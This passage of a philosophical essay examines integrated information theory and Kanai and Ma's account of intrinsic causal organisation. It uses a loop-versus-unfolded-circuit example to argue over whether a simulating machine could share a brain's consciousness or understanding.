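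The theory implies that two systems can perform the same function and differ in consciousness. Kanai and Ma report an argument by Graham Findlay and colleagues (2024) that a computer could simulate another system and be completely equivalent to it in function, yet not have the same experience. For example, a computer that simulates the three-unit network keeps the values of A, B and C in memory, and its processor fetches and changes them. The processor's wiring is the same whether it is simulating the network or calculating wages, so the computer's physical causal structure is very different from the network's.

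However, that structure is itself a functional organisation, since it is a pattern of causes and effects that different materials could share. If someone rebuilt the network from valves that affected one another as the original parts did, the change in material would make no difference under the theory. Chandaria and colleagues therefore count intrinsic causal structure as one of their five levels of functional description.

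Integrated information theory includes a principle called exclusion, according to which a system is conscious only at the grain with the most integrated information. A system could therefore have the right organisation at one grain and not be conscious at that grain, because it was more integrated at another. But whether it is more integrated at another grain also depends on its causal relations, so the sufficient condition for consciousness is still a fact about the system's organisation, though one that covers other grains as well.

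So someone who accepts the theory can agree with Searle that running a program is not enough for consciousness, but reject the organisation claim about consciousness. The theory does not settle whether the same is true of understanding, since a system might understand words without being conscious, or have a highly integrated structure but no language.

### Defining states by their future

Kanai and Ma try to show that functionalists can also take internal causes seriously. They begin with a definition from an earlier paper of theirs, which identifies a state by its complete future role. Let b_s(w) be the output that a system gives if it starts in state s and receives the series of inputs w. Two states s and t then count as the same functional state if and only if

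b_s(w) = b_t(w) for every possible w.

In the drinks machine, S1 and S2 are different states because a nickel releases a drink in S2 but not in S1. If either of two springs could hold the lever in S2, and the machine would respond the same way to every series of coins whichever spring held it, the two arrangements would be a single functional state. The definition does not depend on what anyone calls the states.

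Kanai and Ma now consider this definition incomplete because it covers only the inputs and outputs of the whole system. By this definition, a giant table with an entry for every possible history would have the same functional states as a brain that gave the same responses. They therefore also compare how the systems' parts respond to internal interventions, as their second criterion for intrinsic organisation requires.

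Their example has two components, X and Y, and an input, each of which is 0 or 1. At each tick, X takes Y's old value. Y becomes 1 if exactly one of X's old value and the input was 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is the value of X. One system does this with a loop, in which X and Y affect each other repeatedly. Another unfolds the loop into a long circuit with separate parts for each tick, X₀ and Y₀, then X₁ and Y₁, and so on. Signals in this circuit only go forward.

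Suppose that both components start at 1 and the input is always 0. The two systems give the same outputs until someone interferes with them:

| What happens | Output at the first five ticks |
|---|---|
| Nobody interferes with either system | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Someone holds Y at 0 in the loop | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Someone holds Y₀ at 0 in the unfolded circuit | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 |

If Y is held at 0 in the loop, the unfolded circuit will match it for every input only if every Y part is also held at 0. No single part of the circuit does what Y does in the loop, so the two systems have different organisations. The giant table need not have any part that does Y's job, even for one tick.

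The example also helps with the problem about evolution. In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues objected to integrated information theory that if a loop were conscious and an unfolded circuit with the same outputs were not, no test of behaviour could reveal the difference. This resembles Dennett's objection to Searle. But natural selection could still favour the loop, because it needs only two components however long it runs, whereas the unfolded circuit needs 200 to cover a hundred ticks. Organisms have to build and feed their brains, so an internal difference can matter to survival even if it doesn't show in behaviour. Anyone who looks inside the two systems can also find the difference, which is one of organisation.

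Kanai and Ma agree with integrated information theorists that causal organisation is what counts, but they disagree about which description of it is right, and in particular about what to treat as the parts. They object that treating a computer's hardware elements as its units is an outsider's choice, since the system's own organisation might be clearer in some combination of those elements. They also leave open whether a system could be conscious at several grains at once. If it could, a simulated network might be conscious at its own coarse grain, whatever was true of the hardware. By their test, the computer that runs A, B and C may have the network's organisation, because setting the stored value of B to 0 changes C at the next tick, as it would in the network. But if B must also act on C without going through a processor, the computer does not have that organisation.

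From their definition Kanai and Ma derive a result about simulation. Let K(S) be the intrinsic causal organisation of a system S, and suppose that some mental property Q depends only on this organisation. If a machine M and a brain B have the same organisation, then

K(M) ≅ K(B), so Q(M) = Q(B).

The symbol ≅ means that the two structures match part for part. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that the result follows almost immediately from its assumptions. The result would hold for understanding as well as consciousness, but a defender of the organisation claim would reject the assumption that understanding depends only on organisation.

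They also argue that anyone who denies consciousness to such a machine must identify the relevant structure it lacks. That is a fair demand to make of someone who merely repeats that simulated water isn't wet, but less fair to Searle, who could answer that the machine lacks a biological power rather than a structure.

Kanai and Ma reply that if metabolism, electromagnetic fields or precise timing matter, the machine must reproduce them too. This makes their view hard to refute, because whatever biologists discover to be important becomes part of the organisation. But it also narrows what a critic can claim. A critic who accepts every such addition and still believes that the material makes a further difference must hold that two systems could respond identically to every intervention on every part, down to the smallest, even though only one of them understood Chinese.
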